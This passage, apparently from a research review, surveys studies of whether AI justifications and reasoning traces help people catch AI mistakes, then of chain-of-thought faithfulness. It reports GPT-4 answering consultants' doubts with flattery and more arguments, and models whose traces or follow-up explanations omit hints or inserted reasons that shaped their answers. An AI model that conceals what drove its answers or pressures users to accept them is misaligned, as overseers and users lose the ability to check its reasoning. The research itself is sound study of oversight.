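If justifications work by persuasion, more persuasive ones should have larger effects. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 online participants in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Half judged from a short table of facts whether a person's income was above a threshold, and half whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o supplied a prediction for each case and was right on about three-quarters of the income cases and two-thirds of the student cases.

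For each task, one group of 40 participants saw only the prediction. Three other groups also saw a justification, which the researchers asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to encourage people to read it. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four displays (p = 0.44), although Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive text would raise reliance and lower accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral justification than with the prediction alone, but the effect seemed to fade with the most persuasive version. Participants may have discounted that version because its language was exaggerated and manipulative. They also took much longer to answer when they saw it.

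Even the neutral text raised reliance, so the presence of a justification seems to matter more than how forcefully it is worded. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, which may explain why accuracy stayed flat. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, following both right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often would raise accuracy by only two points, probably too little for this experiment to detect.

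The justifications did not make participants more accurate, even though participants got feedback after every case. This result also bears on the idea that explanations help when people get feedback.

### Screening submissions to MIT Solve

Lane and colleagues tested justifications on real decisions with MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures through annual competitions. Using a checklist of objective and subjective criteria, 72 experts and 156 other screeners decided which of 48 submissions to a 2024 health competition should advance to the next round.

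GPT-4 recommended whether to pass or fail each submission. The researchers compared screening without AI, with only the recommendation, and with the recommendation plus a written justification. They randomly assigned each screener to two of these three conditions and collected 3,002 decisions.

Lane and Boussioux (2025) report that screeners with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a submission. AI help also made screeners 19 percentage points more likely to agree with GPT-4's recommendation, and this effect was largest when GPT-4 recommended rejection.

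Lane and colleagues found that justifications affected screeners' decisions mainly on subjective criteria. When GPT-4 recommended failing a submission on a subjective criterion, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they saw a justification. On objective criteria, justifications made no significant difference. Experts and non-experts responded alike.

Following GPT-4 more often did not lead to better choices. A later paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that screeners did better with either kind of AI help than without it, but that justifications did not further improve their decisions.

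A 2026 version of the research, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), is less favourable to justifications. It reports that only recommendations without justifications improved decisions. People who saw justifications wrongly rejected more submissions, because they were especially ready to follow GPT-4 when it recommended rejection. The two versions differ on whether justified recommendations were better than no AI at all. In both, justifications led people to follow GPT-4 more often, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone.

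"Wrongly" here means an independent panel of experts thought the submission should have advanced. Nobody yet knows which of these young projects will succeed, so the panel's opinion is the best available standard, though it is weaker than a confirmed diagnosis.

Lane and colleagues suggest that screeners read the justification instead of checking the submission. Recordings of mouse movements offer some support for this. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on an objective criterion, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a justification. But screeners who already doubted a recommendation may have clicked more, so the recordings do not establish that closer reading caused them to overrule it.

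### Asking for more explanation

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a dashboard of conventional explanations with a chat interface through which people could ask for explanations. The chat interface helped people understand the AI better and made them trust it more. But both groups over-relied on the AI, and over-reliance increased when a language model ran the conversation. The researchers suspect that both interfaces made people feel they understood the AI better than they did.

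When users question a language model's answer, it can also respond with more arguments for the same answer. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, many of which asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its suggestions.

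When consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 typically replied with more figures supporting it. If they pressed further, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept the same recommendation. The transcripts show how GPT-4 responded to questioning, but not how often it misled the consultants. GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones may respond differently, but a second justification from the same model is still not an independent check on the first.

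### Puzzles and logic questions

Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments with university students, two on visual puzzles and one on logic questions, and found very different results on the two kinds of task. The previous section mentioned the first puzzle experiment under the title of the paper's revised version, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*.

Each puzzle was a grid of three rows and three columns of shapes with one panel missing. Participants had to work out the pattern and pick the missing panel from eight options. In the first experiment, 27 students answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing either a written justification or a heat map. Across both kinds of explanation, the results were:

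| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy but not their confidence, while its explanation improved their confidence but not their accuracy. When the AI's answer differed from their own, people who were least confident at the start adopted it 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident.

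The second experiment divided 100 students into five groups of 20, each of which saw a different display or no AI. Every student attempted ten hard puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them. Students who worked alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Those who saw only the AI's answer solved 53.5%, compared with 57.0% for those who also saw a justification and 60.5% for those who saw the probability that the AI assigned to each option. The differences between the displays were not statistically significant.

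Students shown justifications corrected 13 of the 80 wrong AI answers they saw (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) for students shown probabilities. Correcting an answer meant both rejecting it and finding the right one. The samples were small, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

Mistakes may also have been easier to spot in one group than in the other, which weakens the comparison. The answers with justifications came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, while those with probabilities came from a specialised puzzle-solving network. Cohen and colleagues also chose the puzzles separately for each display to keep accuracy at 60% in every group.

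For the third experiment, 80 students answered ten difficult questions of the kind used in the US law school entrance exam. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers again chose the questions so that it was right on six. There were four groups of 20:

| What students saw | Accuracy | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected the AI's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
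| Answer and ChatGPT-5's justification | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students who saw ChatGPT-5's justifications scored 24 points higher than those who saw only its answers. Of those points, 16 came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. The students who saw justifications also scored 12.5 points above the AI's own 60%. Outscoring the AI is a stricter test, and people with AI advice often fail it. A greater general willingness to agree with the AI cannot explain this result, because it would have led students to correct fewer mistakes.

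However, each group had only 20 students, and the evidence on correcting mistakes comes from only four questions. Much of the improvement could be due to justifications that happened to expose the error in one or two of those questions.

The justifications were also unusual. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain its best choice in three or four lines. For the logic questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on each of the four options in a sentence or two and to say how confident it was in each. The logic justifications were therefore closer to arguing both sides than to defending a single answer, and a student could read something about the right option even when the AI had chosen a wrong one.

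The probabilities were less informative on the logic questions than on the puzzles. ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, which left students with no warning. On the puzzles, the network tended to spread its probabilities over several options.

The first version of the paper argued that fluent explanations raise confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy, and that ratings such as trust are poor guides to performance. The revised version concludes instead that no display was best on both tasks, which fits the data better, including the trust ratings. In the second and third experiments, students scored highest with the display they trusted most, which was probabilities for the puzzles (trust rating 4.54 out of 5) and justifications for the logic questions (4.45).

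### Language models in place of participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models in their place. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), language models tried five tasks with and without written explanations of a forecasting model's predictions. Earlier research had rated such explanations as high quality, but they did not significantly improve accuracy on four of the tasks, and on the fifth, accuracy fell from 30% to 15%. Results with a placebo text suggested that the presence of an explanation, not its content, made the models more confident.

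Such an experiment tests the text more than people. A capable language model should often be able to catch a mistake if the explanation contains the information needed to do so, so failure is some reason to doubt that the explanation would help anyone. But this is weak evidence, because language models are less reliable judges when a task requires specialist knowledge or checking numbers, as these tasks did. The results also can't show whether a tired doctor or a hurried loan officer would be more easily reassured than a language model. The researchers think people might do worse, but they have not tested this.

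Language models that stand in for human judges may be more useful for choosing which explanations to test on people. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) compared how 14 language models and 216 people rated written explanations for recommendations. The models often disagreed about the exact ratings, and people disagreed with one another even more. But some models ranked the explanations in roughly the same order as people did, so a developer could use them to narrow a long list before recruiting participants. These ratings don't show whether the explanations improve decisions, because people can rate an explanation highly without making a better decision.

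### Where justifications have helped

Justifications seem to help most when readers can check them against material in front of them. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student who is told that option C contradicts the passage can reread both. The puzzles also contained everything needed, but to check a justification, students had to translate a verbal description back into shapes and positions, and few could solve the puzzles unaided.

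The other tasks gave people less to check. Two people with the same age, job and education can earn different incomes, so those facts can't show for certain whether someone earns more than a given amount. At MIT Solve, justifications made screeners agree with GPT-4 more often on the subjective criteria, where they had no facts that could prove it wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who were given sources could check the answers, and they accepted fewer wrong ones.

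Being able to check a justification is probably not enough to improve decisions. Bansal and colleagues used similar logic questions, and their explanations did not improve decisions more than a confidence score did. ChatGPT-5's justifications may have worked better because they covered every option, while most of Bansal and colleagues' explanations supported only the AI's answer. But Cohen and colleagues also used a newer model and harder questions, and they caution that their experiments cannot isolate the cause.

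The effect of a justification also depends on the reader's knowledge. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives further figures from Xu and colleagues' study of skin conditions. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its diagnosis and by 21.1% if they also saw a justification. The justifications often cited ambiguous features of the image, which untrained people could not assess. Doctors were not significantly more accurate with justifications than with the diagnosis alone, but their confidence better predicted whether they were right.

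## Does showing a model's step-by-step reasoning help users catch its mistakes?

People tend to trust a language model more when they see its reasoning, but there is little evidence that this helps them catch mistakes. In an experiment with 559 people, a summary of the reasoning did not change scores on logic questions, and people who saw a full reasoning trace scored lower. In a smaller experiment, however, people who saw traces accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. Participants in that experiment accepted the fewest wrong answers when they read arguments both for and against the AI's answer.

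### What users see

A model writes its reasoning trace before it answers, so the trace can contain false starts, doubts and repeated checks. DeepSeek R1, which shows its full traces, produced a typical one when asked to evaluate an integral. The trace starts with a known shortcut, followed by the question "Is that property always valid?" and a proof that it is. It then shows the calculation and another check of the same conditions. Such doubts and repeated checks could warn a reader that an answer is unreliable, or they could simply be how the model writes.

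Most people never see a model's actual reasoning traces. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries instead, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026). *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT usually puts this material in a drop-down panel, which users can ignore.

Some models with downloadable weights, including R1, show their raw reasoning. Researchers disagree about the visible reasoning of gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of downloadable models. Fernandes and colleagues treat it as a complete trace, while Palod and colleagues describe it as commentary that the model might have written afterwards.

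Raw traces can be very long. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of more than 15,000 tokens, or word fragments, for a small version of R1 on maths questions. A trace may also be unfaithful. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), for example, researchers changed models' answers by inserting text into their traces, but the models did not report this influence when asked. Most experiments with users test only how a trace affects its reader, not whether the trace is faithful.

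### Logic questions with a summary or a full trace

Fernandes and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and analysed results from 559 people in the US. Each person answered ten questions of the kind used in the US law school entrance exam and had to consult a chatbot, shown beside the questions, at least once for each. One group saw only the chatbot's answer. Another saw the answer and a summary of the chatbot's reasoning. A third saw the full reasoning trace and could then press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was right exactly half the time.

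| What people saw | Correct answers (out of 10) | Their own estimate | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full trace, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

People who saw full reasoning traces scored about seven percentage points lower than people who saw only the answer, and summarized traces made no detectable difference. The team had predicted that both kinds of trace would raise scores. Both groups that saw reasoning trusted the AI significantly more.

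Participants in all three groups overrated their performance. Those who saw full traces overrated it most, because they scored lower without realising it. In each group, people's estimates were almost unrelated to their scores, with correlations of about 0.1 or less. They judged their answers to individual questions slightly better, with confidence about 5 to 7 points higher on a 100-point scale when they were right than when they were wrong. Seeing the reasoning did not increase that difference.

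Participants' comments suggest that many treated the reasoning as a reason not to think for themselves. In the full-trace group, 35% described the chatbot as their main source of answers, compared with 28% in the summary group. One person with full traces "just followed exactly what it suggested". Only 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group described working out their own answer and then comparing it with the AI's. Another 10% of the full-trace group found the text a burden, and some asked the chatbot for a shorter version.

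If people deferred to the AI more, that would explain the lower scores, since anyone who always followed this AI would have scored 5 out of 10. But the scores alone don't show whether people followed more bad advice or were confused by the text.

The full traces also came from a different model. GPT-5 supplied the answers and summaries for the other two groups, but its full traces are hidden, so the team used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, for the third. The two models scored the same on the ten questions, but they may have differed in style and in the kinds of mistakes they made. The team added the button to make people think before they saw the answer, but it also let them move on without seeing the answer at all. The harm from full traces may therefore be specific to this model and this screen. The comparison between summaries and answers alone is easier to interpret because GPT-5 produced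 both.

### Why summaries did not help when justifications had

Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, found that ChatGPT-5's justifications raised students' scores on similar logic questions by 24 percentage points. Chance may explain part of the difference, because Cohen and colleagues had only 20 students in each group, while Fernandes and colleagues had more than nine times as many. The averages and spreads in the larger experiment give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of a summary that runs from about 4 percentage points worse to 2 points better, so a gain near 24 points is very unlikely in that setting.

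The texts also differed in content, since ChatGPT-5's justifications covered every option, while a summary of a reasoning trace mostly describes the steps that led to a single answer.

The two groups of participants also had different amounts to gain from agreeing with the AI. Cohen and colleagues' students scored 48.5% when they saw only the AI's answers, while the AI scored 60%, so they could have gained more than 11 points by accepting every answer. Fernandes and colleagues' participants scored 62% with answers alone, above the AI's 50%, so they could improve only by choosing better when to agree. The summaries did not help them do that.

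### Judging answers to problems people cannot solve

Palod and colleagues chose problems too hard for most of their participants, because people who can solve a problem themselves may not need the AI's reasoning. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and showed them R1's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's most selective engineering colleges. Each person judged the correctness of eight answers, four of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

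There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answer, one saw R1's raw trace, and one saw another model's summary of the trace. Of the other two, one saw a one-sided justification of the answer and the other saw arguments for and against it, both written after the fact by a different model.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | *d′* |
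|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

The last column is the measure of discrimination from the first section, calculated from the two acceptance rates.

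Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided justifications persuade people to accept right and wrong answers alike, and that only two-sided arguments improved people's judgement. The figures for raw traces do not fit this conclusion. People who saw traces accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who did not, and almost the same share of the wrong ones. They distinguished right answers from wrong ones at least as well as people who read two-sided arguments.

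The account fits one-sided justifications better, since people who read them accepted more answers, both right and wrong. Even so, acceptance rose by about 14 points for right answers and only 4 for wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues use "false trust" to mean the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In their results, it was highest when people saw only the answer, although they write that adding traces or justifications increased it. People accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones with both two-sided arguments and summaries, though the differences were smaller with summaries. Palod and colleagues describe only two-sided arguments as having both effects.

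The traces still did not help people catch mistakes. People accepted more than half of the wrong answers, both with traces and with no explanation. Traces helped people recognise right answers, while two-sided arguments seem to have helped them judge both right and wrong answers. Overall, the two formats led to about the same number of correct judgements. At these rates, traces would do better with an AI that is right more than about half the time, and two-sided arguments would do better with a less accurate one. Two-sided arguments would also be safer wherever accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

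All these comparisons are uncertain. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to about seven fewer accepted mistakes. Palod and colleagues give no significance tests. If every judgement were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accepting wrong answers would run from a 21-point fall to a 7-point rise. For raw traces, it would run from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise, so the harm that Palod and colleagues describe is possible. The rise in accepting right answers is more certain, at 2 to 28 points. The true ranges are probably wider, because each person made eight judgements and everyone saw four of the same problems.

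### How two-sided arguments might work

For the two-sided version, Palod and colleagues asked the model to list reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might be incorrect. R1's answer to the integral was right. The reasons against it were all mistakes someone could make on such a problem, such as forgetting a factor of one half, with no evidence that R1 had made any of them. A careful reader might notice that this case was weak and accept the answer.

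When an answer is wrong, the argument against it can point to a real error. But the model has to find that error, and the reader has to recognise that the objection is stronger than a list of things that could go wrong. Readers who cannot tell the difference may start to doubt right answers too. This could be why people accepted fewer right answers with two-sided arguments than with raw traces, although that difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

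### When an unhelpful trace is useful

After each judgement, participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided justifications, even though a different model had written these afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the raw traces, which were the only texts R1 had produced while working out its answer.

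When people found R1's reasoning trace helpful, they accepted its answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgements were correct. These figures imply that R1 was wrong in about 45% of the cases with a helpful trace and 56% of those with an unhelpful one. So an unhelpful trace was a weak sign of a wrong answer, and people seem to have used it. However, they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

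Traces seemed to help only when people did not already know the answer. When people said they could not solve a problem, 59% of their judgements were correct with a raw trace, compared with 47% with the answer alone. When they thought they might solve it with more time, the figures were 62% and 47%. But when they said they knew the answer immediately, 64% were correct with a trace and 80% without one. Splitting groups of 25 leaves few judgements in each part, so the pattern is only suggestive.

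### Finding the faulty step

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether the layout of a model's reasoning makes it easier for people to find where it went wrong. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and planted a single error, either a miscalculation or a false premise, in some of the solutions. The solutions were written in response to prompts and were much tidier than a raw reasoning trace.

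The 50 participants, recruited through announcements in university classes, looked for the faulty step and later named their favourite format.

| Format | Named as favourite | Found the planted error | Reported an error in a sound solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Solution based on a template | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
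| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

People did best with plain steps, although 62% preferred one of the three more structured formats (a plan, smaller problems or a template). The mismatch was clearest for the plan, which was narrowly the most popular format (13 people preferred it and 11 preferred plain steps) but one of the worst for finding errors. Structure did not always hide mistakes, because people also found most of the errors in the series of smaller problems. However, that format led them to report the most errors that were not there, even though they chose it more often than any other as the best for critical evaluation.

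Trust sometimes matched performance. Participants said they would rely most on the plain steps, the format in which they were best at finding errors.

These results need a larger test. Each person saw each format only once in the error task, so the difference in false alarms between plain steps and smaller problems may reflect the responses of only a few people. The comparison of planted errors is also uneven because, on factual questions, Lim and colleagues planted errors only in the smaller problems and the template, so people working with those formats faced a different mix of mistakes.

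### Missing steps and confident wording

Some mistakes are harder to see than others, however the reasoning is laid out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an AI's moral verdict on a scene presented in a picture and a short text. The verdict came with step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers had either left sound or altered to contain one flaw. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

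| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing a necessary step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradicted itself | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Contained an invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers can find a contradiction or an invented detail on the page, but to notice a missing step they have to know what should have been there. Park and colleagues examined reasoning that six AI models had produced without any planted errors, and found that missing steps were the most common flaw. These are especially hard to detect in products that show summaries of the reasoning. A summary always omits something, so a reader cannot easily tell whether the model skipped a step or the summary left it out.

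People who missed a flaw trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 compared with 3.23), while those who reported an error gave an average rating of 1.99. Trust also correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). On moral questions, trusting a system when one agrees with its verdict is not necessarily careless, since people can have their own good reasons for agreeing with a poorly argued verdict.

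Park and colleagues also varied the wording of the reasoning. Some people read a confident version with words such as "definitely" and "obvious", some read a neutral version, and some read a hedged version with words such as "might" and "perhaps". People reported errors 40.5% of the time with confident wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 50.4% with hedged wording. Confident wording made people significantly less likely to report an error than neutral wording, but the average trust rating was 2.70 with both, so a developer who measured only trust would have missed the effect.

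These percentages seem to cover both sound and flawed reasoning, because they are too low to be averages over the flawed versions alone. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors, whether or not there were any, as well as worse at spotting real ones. The effect was largest for missing steps, where readers have the least evidence of a mistake.

### Making traces easier to read

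If people can't use raw traces because they are long and disorganized, better presentation might help. Felder and colleagues built ReTrace, a tool that uses a second language model to divide R1's traces into phases such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it. Each phase has a short summary, and users can click through to the original text. One version shows the phases as blocks and the other as a timeline.

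Eighteen people each used both ReTrace displays and the raw text, on a different problem each time. With the displays, they wrote better summaries of the model's strategy, and most measures of effort were lower. One participant described the raw text as "a book without chapters". When people used the raw text to estimate how much of the trace was checking, they were typically off by about 15 percentage points. Their estimates with ReTrace were almost exact, but only because the display showed the figure. Seventeen of the 18 preferred one of the visual displays to the raw text.

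Understanding the trace better did not make people better at judging the answer. They judged it correctly in 17 of 18 cases with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. Felder and colleagues chose problems that were easy to check, such as adding up how many clips a girl sold in two months, so there was almost no room for improvement. Seeing the model check its work repeatedly made some participants more doubtful, but most said that understanding the process made them more confident.

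Developers have little reason to expect raw traces to become readable on their own. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared several kinds of trace as training material for language models and asked people to rate how easy each trace was to follow. Training on R1's traces produced the most accurate models, but people found those traces the hardest to understand and the most tiring to read. Traces generated by a conventional algorithm were the easiest to interpret and improved the models least. Summaries and after-the-fact explanations of R1's traces were easier to read than the originals but less useful for training.

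### "Thinking" as a social signal

The text that a chatbot displays while it "thinks" need not contain any reasoning about the user's problem. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Two of the three groups saw a panel for five seconds before the advice appeared. The panel showed one group a statement about being empathetic and non-judgemental, and the other a statement about relying on evidence and expert knowledge. GPT-4o wrote the statements separately from the advice, and its instructions for the advice were the same for all three groups.

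People who saw the empathetic statement rated the chatbot as warmer than people who saw no thinking (4.71 versus 4.01 out of 7). Those who saw the statement about expertise gave higher ratings on a scale that combined trust with feeling understood (71.6 versus 61.7 out of 100). Neither statement significantly changed how competent people thought the chatbot was or how much they wanted to use it again. One participant said of the pause, "It seemed like it was considering my situation carefully", but others found the display fake or irritating.

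Cox and colleagues did not test whether people could tell good advice from bad. Part of the effect may have come from the five-second pause, since the group without visible thinking did not see the panel. But people rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and understanding even though the statement about expertise gave them no information about the quality of the advice that followed.

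## How far can a very large model be explained?

Researchers can explain parts of what a large language model does, but nobody can yet fully explain why it gave a particular answer. The model's own account may omit something that influenced the answer. A full record of the internal computation would be too long for anyone to read, and any account short enough to read leaves things out, usually without indicating what is missing. Explanations can still be useful, especially when the reader can check them without relying on the model.

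### Planting a hint

To judge whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need to know what influenced the answer. In a planted-hint test, they supply the influence themselves:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask the same question again and add a hint towards another option. One example, from *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), is "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", with the chosen option in place of X.
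3. If the model now picks the suggested option, the hint has probably changed its answer.
4. They read the model's explanation or reasoning trace. If it argues for the new answer and never mentions the professor, it is unfaithful, because it omits the factor that made the difference.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, according to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026). "Chain of thought" means a reasoning trace. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) recounts early results suggesting that models' written reasoning often justified an answer after the fact. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues then applied the test to models trained to write reasoning traces and found that the traces rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced the answers.

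An explanation can fail this test even when the answer is right. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave a model the hint "I think the answer is …, but I'm not sure," with the correct answer filled in. The study kept only the cases in which the model was wrong without the hint, right with it, and did not mention it in the trace. Only three cases had to be discarded because the model acknowledged in the trace that it had deferred to the suggestion. Someone who checked the remaining answers would have found them correct and had no reason to doubt the reasoning.

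A single changed answer is weak evidence, because a model can give different answers to the same question by chance. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* addresses this by having two of its three small models work through each question 500 times without a hint and 500 times with each of the main hints.

Suppose a model picks option C in 20 of 100 runs without a hint and in 70 of 100 with one. The hint changed the answer in at least about 50 runs. If the traces mention the hint in only 10 runs, then in at least about 40 runs the hint changed the answer and the trace omitted it. Nobody can tell which runs those were, because some of the 70 would have ended in C anyway.

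A trace that fails the test is incomplete, but some of what it contains may still be true. The professor's opinion might have led the model to spend more of its reasoning on option C and find a sound argument for it. The trace would then include a real step but omit what prompted it.

Planted hints are also artificial, but unfaithful reasoning occurs without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who asked leading models pairs of questions such as "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". A model may answer "Yes" to both and give reasons each time. These answers contradict each other, so something other than the stated reasons probably pushed the model towards "Yes".

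The missing information can be present inside the model before it writes a word. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* also reports results from Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), who used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Probes applied before the trace began did as well as a second language model that read the whole trace, and probes applied after the trace did better than the second model.

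### Inserting a reason into the trace

Planting a hint tests whether something outside the reasoning trace influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, researchers instead put a reason into the trace itself, checked whether the answer changed, and then asked the model why.

The researchers wrote 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each request, there was one item that the models almost always included, in this case Einstein. They then started the model's trace with a reason to leave that item out, and the model continued as if it had written the reason itself. Some reasons were hostile, such as avoiding Einstein because "I HATE HUMAN", while others were plausible, such as avoiding him because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name.

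Three models answered each request 100 times with no inserted text, 100 times with a hostile reason and 100 times with a plausible one. This produced 45,000 answers, 30,000 of them after an insertion. The follow-up question was "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?", or its equivalent for the other lists.

| Model | Item kept, nothing inserted | Item kept, hostile reason | Item kept, plausible reason | Hostile reason disclosed | Plausible reason disclosed |
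|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The traces clearly mattered, since changing them changed most of the answers. But when the researchers asked about the missing item, the models usually gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting a diversity of scientific fields.

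The result casts more doubt on explanations that a model writes afterwards than on traces, because anyone who read the trace would have seen the instruction to avoid Einstein. If a chatbot hid the trace and offered a justification on request, its user would have seen only the unrelated reason.

Some of the disclosure rates may also be too low. The researchers report 30,000 follow-up questions, which implies that they asked why the item was missing even when the model had kept it. R1 kept the item in 43.6% of cases with a plausible reason. If none of those cases counted as a disclosure, R1's disclosure rate for plausible reasons rises from 35.3% to about 63% of the cases where it left the item out (35.3 divided by 56.4). The same correction raises its rate for hostile reasons only to about 7%.

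R1 and Qwen3-235B thus often reported a respectable reason and rarely a hateful one. The researchers found that patterns of internal activity associated with flattery and deception were strong while the models gave substitute explanations. Training may also have made the models unlikely to repeat hateful text in an answer, whatever its source.

### Answers that settle early

A reasoning trace can also look like deliberation when the answer is already fixed. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted small models after every sentence of their reasoning and made them answer at once. This gave a sequence of answers for each question, starting with the model's answer before any reasoning.

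With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed during the trace on only 32% of questions, averaged over all tasks. On multiple-choice questions, about half the traces had no change. When the task was to choose a software tool, the answer almost never changed.

The model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its answer last changed. This average counts the whole trace when the answer never changed. Stopping early saved about 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by 2%.

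Datta and colleagues suggest that the later text may be an explanation written after the decision. Some of it could equally be checking, which is useful even when it confirms the answer, like adding up a bill twice. Stopping early slightly reduced accuracy, which suggests that the later reasoning occasionally mattered.

Still, when a trace checks an answer several times and confirms it each time, the checks are not necessarily independent support. They may only repeat the answer the model had reached at the start. The largest model in the study had 30 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and answers to harder problems may depend more on the reasoning.

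### When a model has to write its reasoning down

A reasoning trace is more informative when the model cannot reach the answer without it. Most people cannot multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, so their written working has to contain most of the calculation. The same should be true of a language model when a problem is too long to solve internally.

Researchers have tested this with hints that take some work to decode. A hint might give the number of the right option as the remainder when 17 × 23 is divided by 4, rather than stating that the answer is C. The product is 391 and the remainder is 3, so the answer is the third option, C. If a model needs written steps to work this out, its trace will show that it used the hint.

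*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) extended an earlier experiment of this kind to eleven models and added four types of coded hint to the original arithmetic. How much a model needed to write depended on both the model and the hint. For example, most models could solve the deductive puzzles without written reasoning, but gpt-oss-120b and OLMo3-32B needed it for the harder ones.

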